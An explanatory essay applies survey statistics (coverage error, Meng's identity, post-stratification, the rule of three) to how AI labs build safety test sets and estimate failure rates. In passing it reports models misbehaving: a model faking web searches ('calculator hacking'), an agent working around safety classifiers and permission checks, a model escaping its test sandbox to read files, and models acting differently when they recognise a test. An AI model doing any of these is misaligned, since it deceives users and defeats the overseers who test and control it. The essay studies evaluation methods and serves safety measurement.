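# Coverage error in safety evaluation sets drawn from internal testers

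## Where safety test prompts come from and what they are meant to represent

Companies that build large language models test each new model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before they release it. They usually use an evaluation set, a collection of prompts or scenarios that testers run through the model while a grader (a person or another model) decides which responses count as failures. The company then publishes the results in a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many of the prompts come from the company's staff, or from people and programs following their instructions. The model's users are a far larger and more varied group. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, with adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below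 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Testers and users can write about self-harm very differently. A staff tester might ask outright, in a single message, for help with hurting oneself, and check that the model declines. A member of the public might write for an hour about a lost job and bad sleep, mention in passing having nobody left to call, and then ask a question about a medicine that would seem ordinary in another context. Both examples are invented, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly describes high-risk conversations as ones in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can. A model could handle the blunt request perfectly and the long conversation badly, and a test set containing only blunt requests would not reveal the failure.

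### How a lab assembles an evaluation set

Safety testing tends to start from a list of risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Testers need prompts for every area and get them from roughly half a dozen sources.

The best-known source of safety test prompts is staff red-teaming, in which employees try to make the model behave badly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an Anthropic product head listed internal red-teaming, internal safety evaluations and external adversarial testing among the checks on the earlier Claude Fable 5. Policy experts on the staff also write test cases. For Anthropic's longer tests, they specify the pretend user's identity, goals and tactics.

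An older Claude model then plays the user, producing a synthetic conversation. Anthropic's newest suite of this kind, on covert influence campaigns, has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. The 160 conversations therefore represent only sixteen ideas of what such a campaign looks like, and running the simulator for longer would not add new ones. OpenAI also uses attacker models, which write prompts meant to get past another model's refusals.

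Labs also draw test prompts from records of internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Other prompts come from outside contractors. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data work platforms, and a specialist firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1. Labs also reuse conversations and tasks that released models have handled for users, usually after selecting or adapting them. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" consist of difficult examples from this traffic. Anthropic's election test has 300 prompts that break its rules and 300 harmless ones, all modelled on patterns in real usage.

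Labs combine these sources in different proportions and differ in how much they disclose about the mix. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, describe the common industry mix as synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and production prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. They judge that most such evaluations cover too little, represent usage poorly and are easy for a model to recognise as tests.

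### Target population, sampling frame and coverage error

Survey researchers have worked on a very similar problem since the 1940s. Their framework, total survey error, divides the difference between an estimate and the truth into errors with separate causes. *Survey Methodology* (Groves, Fowler and colleagues, 2009), a standard textbook, defines one of these, coverage error, as the gap between the target population and the sampling frame. In safety testing, the target population is all the uses that a claim covers, for example every conversation that adults will have with a chatbot in the three months after its release. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the tested cases are drawn.

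Many evaluation sets have no written sampling frame, so the frame is in effect whatever prompts the staff could think of, plus whatever logs they were allowed to keep. Eckman and Kreuter, in *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, describe the ideal, in which every member of the target population has a known and positive probability of selection. Nobody knows how likely a policy expert in an office is to think of a particular kind of conversation, and for some kinds the probability must be close to zero.

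The *Coverage error* entry in the University of Michigan's survey glossary describes several forms the mismatch can take. Undercoverage means that the frame lacks some units of the target population, as when no tester writes in the language of a large group of users. A frame can also include units from outside the population, such as an elaborate attack that no customer would attempt. Or several frame units can correspond to one population unit, as when a set contains twenty paraphrases of the same trick.

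A large set does not fix these problems. The usual example is the 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which Matthew Salganik describes in his textbook *Bit by Bit*. The magazine sent ballots to 10 million people, drawn mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The returned ballots pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. People with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and leaned towards Landon, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. Salganik distinguishes coverage error, the difference between the frame and the population, from coverage bias, which appears only if the missing people differ from the others in what is being studied. Similarly, if a model fails equally often on the uses that testers left out, the omission does not bias the estimate.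 Otherwise, the bias depends on how large the missing part is and how differently the model behaves there.

Sampling from real conversations reduces coverage error but does not eliminate it. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, which comes much closer to the survey ideal than a collection of red-team prompts. Their sampling frame included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with file attachments and all traffic through the API, which outside developers use to build their own products, such as an assistant for a hospital. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of this filtered set of conversations.

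A safety claim should therefore include the population it applies to, and even the product can make a large difference. On the same harmful single-message requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's words) and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product. The failure rates, 5.33% and 0.47%, differ by a factor of about eleven, so neither can be treated as the failure rate of the model in general.

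### A failure rate needs a unit

A failure rate is the share of units in which the model does what it should not, and the choice of unit can greatly change the number. In Anthropic's suicide and self-harm tests on the API without a system prompt, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's responses to single risky messages were harmless. In the longer tests, where the unit is a whole conversation, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations, give or take 14 points. On claude.ai, the two figures were 100% and 94%.

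Arithmetic alone cannot reliably convert a failure rate per response into a rate per conversation. If a model fails on a share *p* of responses, and failures are independent, then a conversation with *k* responses contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.7% and twenty responses, that probability is 13%. The observed rate was 40%, and length alone probably does not explain the difference. The long conversations build up pressure and ambiguity that the single messages lack, and the graders apply a different standard to them.

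Failures can also be measured by the share of users affected. Williams and colleagues count failures per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response to one user message. One of the behaviours they track is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In deployed traffic for GPT-5.4, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000 turns. Somebody who sends ten messages a day sends 3,650 a year, and if the failures were spread evenly, about 72% of such users would encounter at least one within the year. The failures will not be spread evenly, since people who never ask for calculations are hardly exposed. But a regulator or a parent may well care more about the share of users affected than about the rate per turn.

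For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, a natural unit is a day of work. Williams and colleagues note that one agentic run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that upper limit, an agent that produced 500 completions in a working day would do this on about one day in twenty. For tests of deliberate attack, OpenAI's unit is a set of *n* attempts by the attacker, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

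### Errors that coverage error is not

Three other things can pull a test result away from the rate that users meet, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sampling error comes from testing only some of the cases in the frame. The margin of 14 points on Anthropic's self-harm conversations is an example. If it is a conventional 95% interval for independent conversations, it corresponds to a sample of about 47, and a fresh batch from the same specifications might easily have scored 50% or 70%. Four times as many conversations would halve the margin but would not improve coverage. Anthropic's single-message tests use Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and ten times as many prompts in those languages would still leave a user who writes in Swahili outside the frame. Readers easily miss coverage error because, as Salganik points out, the margin of error printed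 beside a survey result typically reflects sampling error alone.

Deliberately selecting hard cases is often a good design choice. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". These cases belong to the target population but are far more common in the set than in real use. Survey statisticians often oversample small groups and then correct for it by weighting, which means counting some cases more than others so that the mix matches the population. This correction requires a record of how likely each case was to enter the sample, which a lab that picks prompts because they look difficult generally doesn't have.

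Measurement error, which Groves and colleagues define as the gap between the ideal measurement and the response obtained, arises after the model receives the prompt. In safety testing, one source is the grader. Anthropic says that it grades single harmful requests conservatively on purpose, so many responses that discouraged drug use still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. Another source is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Salganik writes in *The total survey error framework*, a section of his book, that bad questions produce bad estimates even when the sampling is perfect, and that the reverse is also true. Similarly, a safety test on perfectly representative conversations can still give the wrong rate if the grader misreads them.

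### Three questions for an evaluation set

Groves and colleagues say that a defining feature of surveys is that they produce statistical descriptions of populations. Evaluation sets often serve other purposes, so it would be unfair to fault them all for failing as surveys. In *Total survey error*, Groves and Lyberg (2010) argue that the total survey error framework has lasting value at the design stage, where researchers balance costs against different kinds of error. For a safety test, that balance depends on which of three questions the lab wants to answer.

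One genuine case is enough to show that a failure can happen. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and read files outside it. This shows that the model is capable of doing so, however typical the test was. Failing to find a case is much weaker evidence that the failure can't happen. A representative sample is a poor tool for finding such cases because nearly all of it consists of ordinary requests, whereas a skilled attacker targets the weak spots.

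Testing whether a new model is better than the old one requires a fair comparison, with the same prompts, grader and settings for both. If the new model does better on every kind of use, the mix of prompts hardly matters, but if it gains in one area and loses in another, the result depends on the mix. Suppose a new model cuts failures on coding tasks from 2% to 1%, while failures on health questions rise from 1% to 2%. If coding makes up 80% of use, the overall failure rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2%, but if it makes up 20%, the rate rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. In a similar reversal, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on harmful single requests through the API but better on claude.ai.

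How a lab selects hard cases can also bias the comparison between an old model and a new one. If it collects prompts that the old model failed, the old model is bound to score badly on them, and the set will leave out prompts that only the new model gets wrong. OpenAI acknowledges part of this in its account of a jailbreak test for Astra, which says the lower scores of two earlier models were expected because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. A gain on such a set is good evidence that the developers fixed known faults, but much weaker evidence that the model fails less often overall.

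Only the question of how often users will meet a failure always requires a representative sample, or one with known selection probabilities that can be weighted to make it representative. It also requires a stated unit and a grader whose error rate is small compared with the failure rate, which is very demanding when that rate is a few per 100,000. Williams and colleagues separate the direction of change from frequency when they check their forecasts after release. "Directional accuracy" measures whether a failure became more or less common, as predicted. "Rate calibration" measures how close the predicted frequency came to the real one, and they call it the most ambitious measure of success. A well-calibrated forecast also gives the direction, but a forecast can get the direction right while its frequency is wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its tests of how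 Astra treats users under 18. It reports that Astra improved on its predecessor in all six categories, but cautions against reading the scores as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use.

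## How incomplete coverage biases a failure rate and what weighting can repair

An evaluation set can give the wrong failure rate because it leaves out some uses or because it includes uses in the wrong proportions. Simple arithmetic can separate these two errors. Weighting can often correct the proportions, but it can't make up for uses that nobody tested.

### The bias from uses that nobody tested

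Suppose that a share *m* of the target population is missing from the sampling frame. Let *C* be the failure rate among the covered uses and *U* the failure rate among the uncovered ones. The failure rate for the whole population is then (1 − *m*)*C* + *mU*. A tester who samples the covered uses perfectly will report *C* instead, so the coverage bias is

*C* − [(1 − *m*)*C* + *mU*] = *m*(*C* − *U*)

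The bias is the share of uses missing from the test set multiplied by the difference in failure rates (covered uses minus missing uses). If the missing uses fail more often, the bias is negative and the model looks safer than it is. The bias does not depend on the number of tested cases, so a larger set does not reduce it.

In an invented example, a lab tests a chatbot on 10,000 staff prompts, each opening one conversation. Public use falls into five strata, groups of similar uses whose failure rates a tester can measure separately.

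| Stratum | Share of public use | Share of staff prompts | Failures per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10% | 70% | 1 |
| Writing | 35% | 20% | 1 |
| Information | 40% | 9.5% | 2 |
| Health | 12% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Companionship | 3% | 0% | 50 |

Multiplying each failure rate by its share and adding the products gives 1.14 failures per 1,000 for the staff mix and 3.95 for the public mix. The public rate is about three and a half times the staff rate, so the lab would understate it by 2.81 failures per 1,000.

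Coverage bias accounts for half of that gap. The four strata that staff cover make up 97% of public use and, in their public proportions, have a failure rate of 2.53 per 1,000. Companionship, which staff don't cover, makes up the other 3%, but it has a failure rate of 50 per 1,000 and produces 38% of the public's failures. The coverage bias is therefore 0.03 × (2.53 − 50), or −1.42. The other 1.39 is the difference between 2.53 and the staff rate of 1.14, and it arises because staff write too many coding prompts and too few about health.

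### Meng's identity

In practice, uses are rarely either fully covered or completely missing. Staff in the example do write health prompts, but far too few. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of any sample average, which applies to both omission and underrepresentation.

Give each of the *N* members of a population a value *G*, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and an indicator *R*, which is 1 if the member is in the sample and 0 if not. Let *f* be the fraction of the population in the sample. The sample average is the population average of *RG* divided by the population average of *R*, and the latter is *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1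 − *f*)). Hence

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*, and *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the sample and being a failure. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample arose, provided that the recorded values are correct, which in a safety test means that the grader makes no mistakes.

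In a simple random sample, *ρ* averages zero and its typical size is about 1/√*N*, which cancels the effect of a large population. When people or prompts enter a sample in some other way, *ρ* need not shrink as the population grows. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He supposed that all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, the 2.3 million answers have the same mean squared error as a simple random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points for 2.3 million answers, but it is about 5 points for 400. Meng named this effect, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate, the Big Data Paradox.

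The same calculation applies to the invented chatbot. If the public holds 10 million conversations and the 10,000 staff prompts are treated as a sample of them, *ρ* is −0.0014. The staff set is then worth about 500 randomly chosen public conversations, a small sample that would contain only about two failures. Increasing the staff set to 100,000 prompts in the same proportions would still leave it worth about 500 conversations, but the 95% margin of error would shrink from 0.66 to 0.21 per 1,000 around the wrong value.

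Nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample alone, because every case in it has *R* = 1. Meng points out that if this were possible, the analyst could compute the error and subtract it. A lab needs outside information, such as failure rates from deployed traffic, to learn how large its *ρ* has been.

### Three vaccine surveys and an official count

The US vaccination campaign of 2021 provided this kind of outside information. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 doses. The Delphi–Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per wave, and the Axios–Ipsos poll about 1,000 per wave. By mid-May their estimates were off by 17, 14 and 4.2 percentage points respectively. Only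 the smallest survey's margins of error usually contained the official figure, which they did in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues used Meng's identity to calculate each survey's effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error. For Delphi–Facebook in April 2021, it was below 10. The official count also has errors, but the Facebook survey was still 14 to 20 points too high in May after allowing for 5% imprecision in the count.

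Weighting explains part of the difference between the surveys. Delphi–Facebook drew its respondents from active Facebook users and weighted them by age and gender, but not by education or race. People with at most a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May.

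Recruitment seems to have mattered more. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the poll overestimated vaccine uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook in the same period. Ipsos recruits its panel from postal addresses and gives internet access to members who have none at home. In that wave, 21 people, about 1% of respondents, were in this offline group. Leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point, so a very small group can shift the overall estimate if its members differ enough from everyone else.

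Later comparisons found similar errors elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* covers two surveys in India, one with a median of 25,000 responses and one with 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37 points on average and the smaller by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, as Bradley and colleagues found when they examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys and two missed the benchmark.

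Failures in safety tests are much rarer than vaccinations were in 2021, so *σ* is small and the error in percentage points will usually be small too. The relative error can still be large. In the example, the staff rate is less than a third of the public rate, although the two differ by less than a third of a percentage point.

### Three kinds of weights

In post-stratification, the analyst sorts the tested cases into strata, computes a failure rate for each stratum, and averages these rates using the strata's known shares of the population instead of their shares of the test set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes a language model's overall failure rate as this kind of weighted average, and also lets the grader's error rates differ between strata.

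In the example, post-stratification can use only the four strata that contain prompts. Their public shares, rescaled to total 100%, are 10.3, 36.1, 41.2 and 12.4%, and the weighted failure rate is 2.53 per 1,000. This removes the error of 1.39 per 1,000 that came from the wrong mix. The error of 1.42 from companionship remains because the set has no companionship prompts to weight.

Post-stratifying on several characteristics at once requires the public share of every combination, such as health questions in Hindi through the API. A lab that knows only the separate totals for topic, language and product can use raking instead. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, then the product shares, and repeats the cycle until all three match. The relationships between the characteristics still come from the test set. If every Hindi prompt that staff wrote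 is about coding, raking will give those coding prompts more weight to bring up the Hindi total, while Hindi health questions stay at zero.

Inverse-probability weighting gives each sampled case a weight of 1/*π*, where *π* is the probability that the case was selected. If a lab draws one in 10,000 coding conversations and one in 100 health conversations from its logs, each sampled coding conversation stands for 10,000 and each health conversation for 100. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the failure rate is the sum of the weighted failures divided by the population size. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses it as a baseline because it is unbiased over repeated samples.

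That guarantee depends on knowing *π*. A lab that samples its own logs knows it because the lab sets the probabilities, but an analyst who has to guess them afterwards can get the weights badly wrong, since a small error in a small probability changes the weight a lot. If the true probability is one in 1,000 and the analyst guesses one in 5,000, the case gets five times the weight it should. Meng adds that analysts often trim extreme weights, but that no such method comes close to the quality of a random sample when the population is large.

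### The cost in precision

One health prompt in the post-stratified example counts 168 times as much as one coding prompt, so a handful of answers can dominate the result. A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which Bradley and colleagues also use, puts the effective sample size of a weighted sample at

*n*/(1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Unlike the effective sample size from Meng's identity, Kish's version ignores bias and measures only the loss of precision. For the 10,000 staff prompts it gives about 1,813, a reduction by a factor of 5.5. Household Pulse, whose weights were also very uneven, lost a factor of 4.4 to 4.8.

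Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,813, which is still too high in this example because the formula treats all cases as equally variable. The heaviest weights fall on health prompts, which also have the highest failure rate of the four covered strata. Computing the variance stratum by stratum gives an effective size of about 730.

The health stratum has only 50 prompts. At a true rate of 10 failures per 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 fails. If the other strata match their true rates exactly, the weighted total is 1.29 per 1,000 with no health failures, 3.76 with one, and 6.24 with two, so it cannot equal the correct value for the covered strata, 2.53.

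In the version of Meng's identity for weighted averages, uneven weights multiply the middle factor by √(1 + CV²/(1 − *f*)), so they reduce the error only if they divide the correlation by more than that. In the example, they multiply the middle factor by 2.35 and divide the correlation by about 4.6, which halves the systematic error. The gain is smaller once chance is included, with the root mean squared error against the true public rate falling from 2.83 to 2.34 per 1,000.

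### Bounds for the missing stratum

If the lab knows nothing about companionship except that it makes up 3% of public use, it can still put limits on the public failure rate. The covered strata contribute 2.45 failures per 1,000 public conversations, so the total is between 2.45, if no companionship conversation fails, and 32.45, if every one does. The width of this interval, 30 per 1,000, is companionship's 3% share, and more prompts in the covered strata will not narrow it.

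It is implausible that every companionship conversation fails, so a lab might want a tighter limit. But a limit based on the covered strata can mislead. If the lab assumes that companionship is no worse than health, the worst covered stratum, the overall rate ranges from 2.45 to 2.75, which excludes the true rate of 3.95. If it assumes at most 100 failures per 1,000 companionship conversations, the range is 2.45 to 5.45, which includes the true rate. The staff data provide no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

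Writing prompts for the missing strata reduces error far more than reweighting the existing ones. If the lab replaces 2,000 of its 7,000 coding prompts with 1,000 about health and 1,000 about companionship, the total stays at 10,000 and all five strata have cases. Provided that the new prompts resemble the conversations they represent, post-stratification then leaves no coverage bias, and the root mean squared error drops from 2.34 to 0.76 per 1,000.

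### What weighting assumes

Post-stratification needs correct population shares. Suppose health is really 20% of public use and information 32%, but the lab still uses its old figures of 12% and 40%. The true failure rate across the covered strata would be 3.19 per 1,000, but the lab would report 2.53. A lab can estimate the shares from usage records, but a new model or product may change what people use it for.

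Every stratum also needs some cases. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a methods review, calls this condition overlap and lists it, along with assumptions about selection, among the requirements for drawing conclusions about a population from a nonrandom sample.

The assumption most likely to fail is that staff prompts resemble public ones within each stratum. A policy expert writing a health prompt may state the symptoms clearly and ask one question, while a worried user may leave out an essential fact. If the model fails on 4 in 1,000 of the staff's health prompts but 10 in 1,000 of the public's, post-stratification with correct shares gives an overall rate of 1.78 per 1,000 instead of 2.53. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, which they call "no concept drift". It requires that people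 with the same characteristics give the same content the same average rating in the lab and in deployment.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated what happens when users who leave ratings don't resemble those who don't. The experiment used 20,000 model responses that GPT-4 had already scored, with a score of 7 or more out of 10 counted as good. Prompts were grouped by topic, and simulated users sometimes left a rating. The share who did so differed between topics, and within a topic dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

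The true share of good responses was 62.5%, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. Inverse-probability weighting by topic raised the estimate to 37.9%, which is still 25 points too low. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed the effect of dissatisfaction and left only the differences between topics, the same weighting came within 0.2 points of the true share. Topic weights thus corrected almost all of the bias from selection by topic, but much less of the bias from selection by quality within a topic.

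A more elaborate statistical model came closer, with an estimate of 54.8% and a 95% interval from 37.6 to 72.0%. Its prior assumptions about how often satisfied users leave ratings, and how much more often dissatisfied users do, were roughly right for the simulated users. The typical ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates was 2.5 in the prior, and the simulation drew its ratios from a range with a median of about 3.2. When dissatisfaction had no effect on response rates, the model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. Outside knowledge about selection can therefore help a great deal, but only if it is approximately correct.

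Finer strata make the resemblance more believable, since two prompts about medicine doses have more in common than two prompts about health, but they leave fewer cases in each. Morandi and Viswanathan dropped 49% of the responses from their analysis because the clustering program they used could not place them in any topic with enough similar prompts.

### Why red-team prompts resist weighting

Staff who write ordinary prompts have at least a rough counterpart in the public, but it is hard to say what the selection probability of an attack prompt would mean. The prompt exists because a tester had an idea, tried it, and perhaps reworded it until it worked. Its presence in the set can therefore depend on the model's answer, which is what the test is supposed to measure. A different tester, or the same one on another day, would have produced other attacks. Kawano and colleagues make a similar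 point about deployed traffic, where conversations that reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag are usually not a probability sample. They add that the labelled cases cannot show whether a model of the selection process is right.

Attack prompts can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the lab in the example replaces a tenth of its staff prompts, chosen at random, with attacks that succeed 5% of the time. The set's failure rate rises from 1.14 to 6.03 per 1,000, well above the public's 3.95. If attacks made up 5.75% of the set, the rate would be 3.95, but only because two errors happened to cancel. Attacks can also make a model look too safe, for instance when they repeat tricks its developers have already trained it to resist, or when they replace ordinary conversations in which it often fails.

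Some prompts in a set labeled "harmful" may also not be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts written for an earlier study to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Counting every compliant answer as a failure would overstate how often the model breaks the policy.

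None of this counts against using red-teaming as what Chouldechova and colleagues call a type of "existence proof", which needs only one genuine case and no weighting.

### Attempts to weight evaluations to a deployment mix

Several recent works apply survey weighting to language models, though most do not test it on measured public use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings. It also warns that even Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit their own prompts and vote on the answers, reflects the people who visit that site. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) computes a "deployment-oriented" score that weights two mathematics tests at 40% and 30%, science questions at 20% and a truthfulness test at 10%. The weights are illustrative, and the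 study reports how the score changes under other weightings.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives an estimator for a deployment-weighted score. The estimator weights each test item by how common its type is in deployment divided by how common that type is in the benchmark. The paper's experiments on eight benchmarks tested the accuracy of the method's separate estimates for each group of items, but did not test the deployment-weighted score.

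Guerdan and colleagues used partly simulated data to test a correction for the difference between lab and deployment. Paid raters may be younger and better educated than a product's users, and may decline to rate upsetting content. Reweighting alone gives high-variance estimates when some kinds of rating are scarce, so they combined it with a model that predicts human ratings, partly from the ratings of an AI system playing people of various backgrounds. The combined estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. Its confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger sampling bias than those of existing methods did, but like any weighting method, it requires information about the target population.

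The best-supported results come from random samples of the population of interest. To show what happens with non-random samples, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they got from a language model. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if they were random. As the samples grew, the bias remained and the 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often. Adding an AI grader's predictions for every response, a popular way to supplement a small number of human labels, does not solve this, because the correction for the grader's mistakes comes from the same biased sample.

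With random samples, their own method improved the estimates both on a benchmark and on the traffic of a deployed agent. It moves the noisy estimate for a small group towards a value predicted from the other groups, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. In the invented example, this would make the estimated health rate less noisy, but it might also lower it towards the rates of the safer strata unless the lab had some independent sign that health was riskier.

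### Whether the bias cancels when two models take the same test

A common reply is that incomplete coverage doesn't matter for comparing models, because if the old and new models run on the same prompts with the same grader, both results are off by the same amount and the difference between them should be right.

A missing stratum can reverse such a comparison, as the mix of prompts did in the earlier example with coding and health questions. Suppose a new version of the chatbot with five strata cuts coding failures from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000, while companionship failures rise from 50 to 70. The staff rate falls 31%, from 1.14 to 0.79, but the public rate rises from 3.95 to 4.50. The gap between the two rates grows from 2.81 to 3.71 even though the evaluation set is unchanged, because the bias depends on how often the model fails in each stratum as well as on the mix of prompts.

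Post-stratification would make the lab more cautious but would not correct the mistake. The weighted rate for the covered strata falls from 2.53 to 2.47, so an apparent improvement of 31% shrinks to 2%. That gain amounts to 0.05 failures per 1,000 public conversations, and a rise in companionship failures from 50 to 51.7 per 1,000 would cancel it. A lab can do this break-even calculation without any companionship data, and the result gives a fair idea of how far to trust the comparison.

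The bias cancels exactly if the failure rate changes by the same amount in every stratum. Otherwise, the measured change can have the right direction but the wrong size. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compared 15 language models on a 57-subject exam, weighting the subjects equally, by their number of questions, or with an emphasis on science and mathematics. The scores changed with the weighting, and the leading model's ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is good evidence that rankings can stay the same when the mix of subjects changes, but the exam had questions in every subject, so it could not test the effect of a missing one. Safety results may also be less uniform than exam scores, as Claude Fable 5.1's opposite results on the API and claude.ai suggest.

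The vaccine surveys show that bias can distort estimated changes over time as well as levels. Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse kept asking nearly the same question, but Bradley and colleagues found that both significantly overestimated how fast uptake was rising. They note that the bias can grow even when each person's willingness to respond stays constant, because the thing being measured changes.

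Chouldechova and colleagues set out more general conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of goals an attacker achieves. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also validly measure its quantity, which requires prompts that represent the goals the claim is about. Running both models on the same staff prompts makes the comparison coherent but does not make those prompts representative of public use.

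Published comparisons sometimes use success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% counted a goal as met if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% allowed one response per goal. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any special attack and with the model set to vary its answers widely, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

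A comparison of two systems can be biased even when the same grader scores both. In one calculation, both systems fail on exactly half of the prompts, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Its grades still give failure rates of 60% and 46%, because the mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the two systems.

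## What few or no failures in testing can show about rare failures

Many safety tests end with no failures, or only one or two. Even if the test set covers public use perfectly, the true failure rate could still be high enough to matter at the scale of public use. How high it could be depends mainly on the number of independent trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of conversations and that a lab tests *n* of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

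(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be less than 5%, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

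If 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A released model that handles ten million conversations a day could then still fail about 3,000 times a day. With one failure in the 10,000, the best estimate is 1,000 failures a day and the upper limit rises to about 4,700. To lower the limit to ten failures a day, the lab would need three million test conversations with no failures.

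The true rate could also be zero, so the limit is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. For example, if ten kinds of failure were all absent from the same 10,000 conversations, adding up their limits would give 30,000 failures a day, which would require all ten rates to be at their limits at once.

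### Which conversations the limit covers

The rule of three applies only to the distribution that the lab sampled. Suppose that a new version of the invented chatbot never fails on coding, writing, information or health, but fails in 50 of every 1,000 companionship conversations, which make up 3% of public use and none of the staff prompts. All 10,000 staff prompts would pass, and the rule would give an upper limit of 3,000 failures a day, but the public would encounter 15,000.

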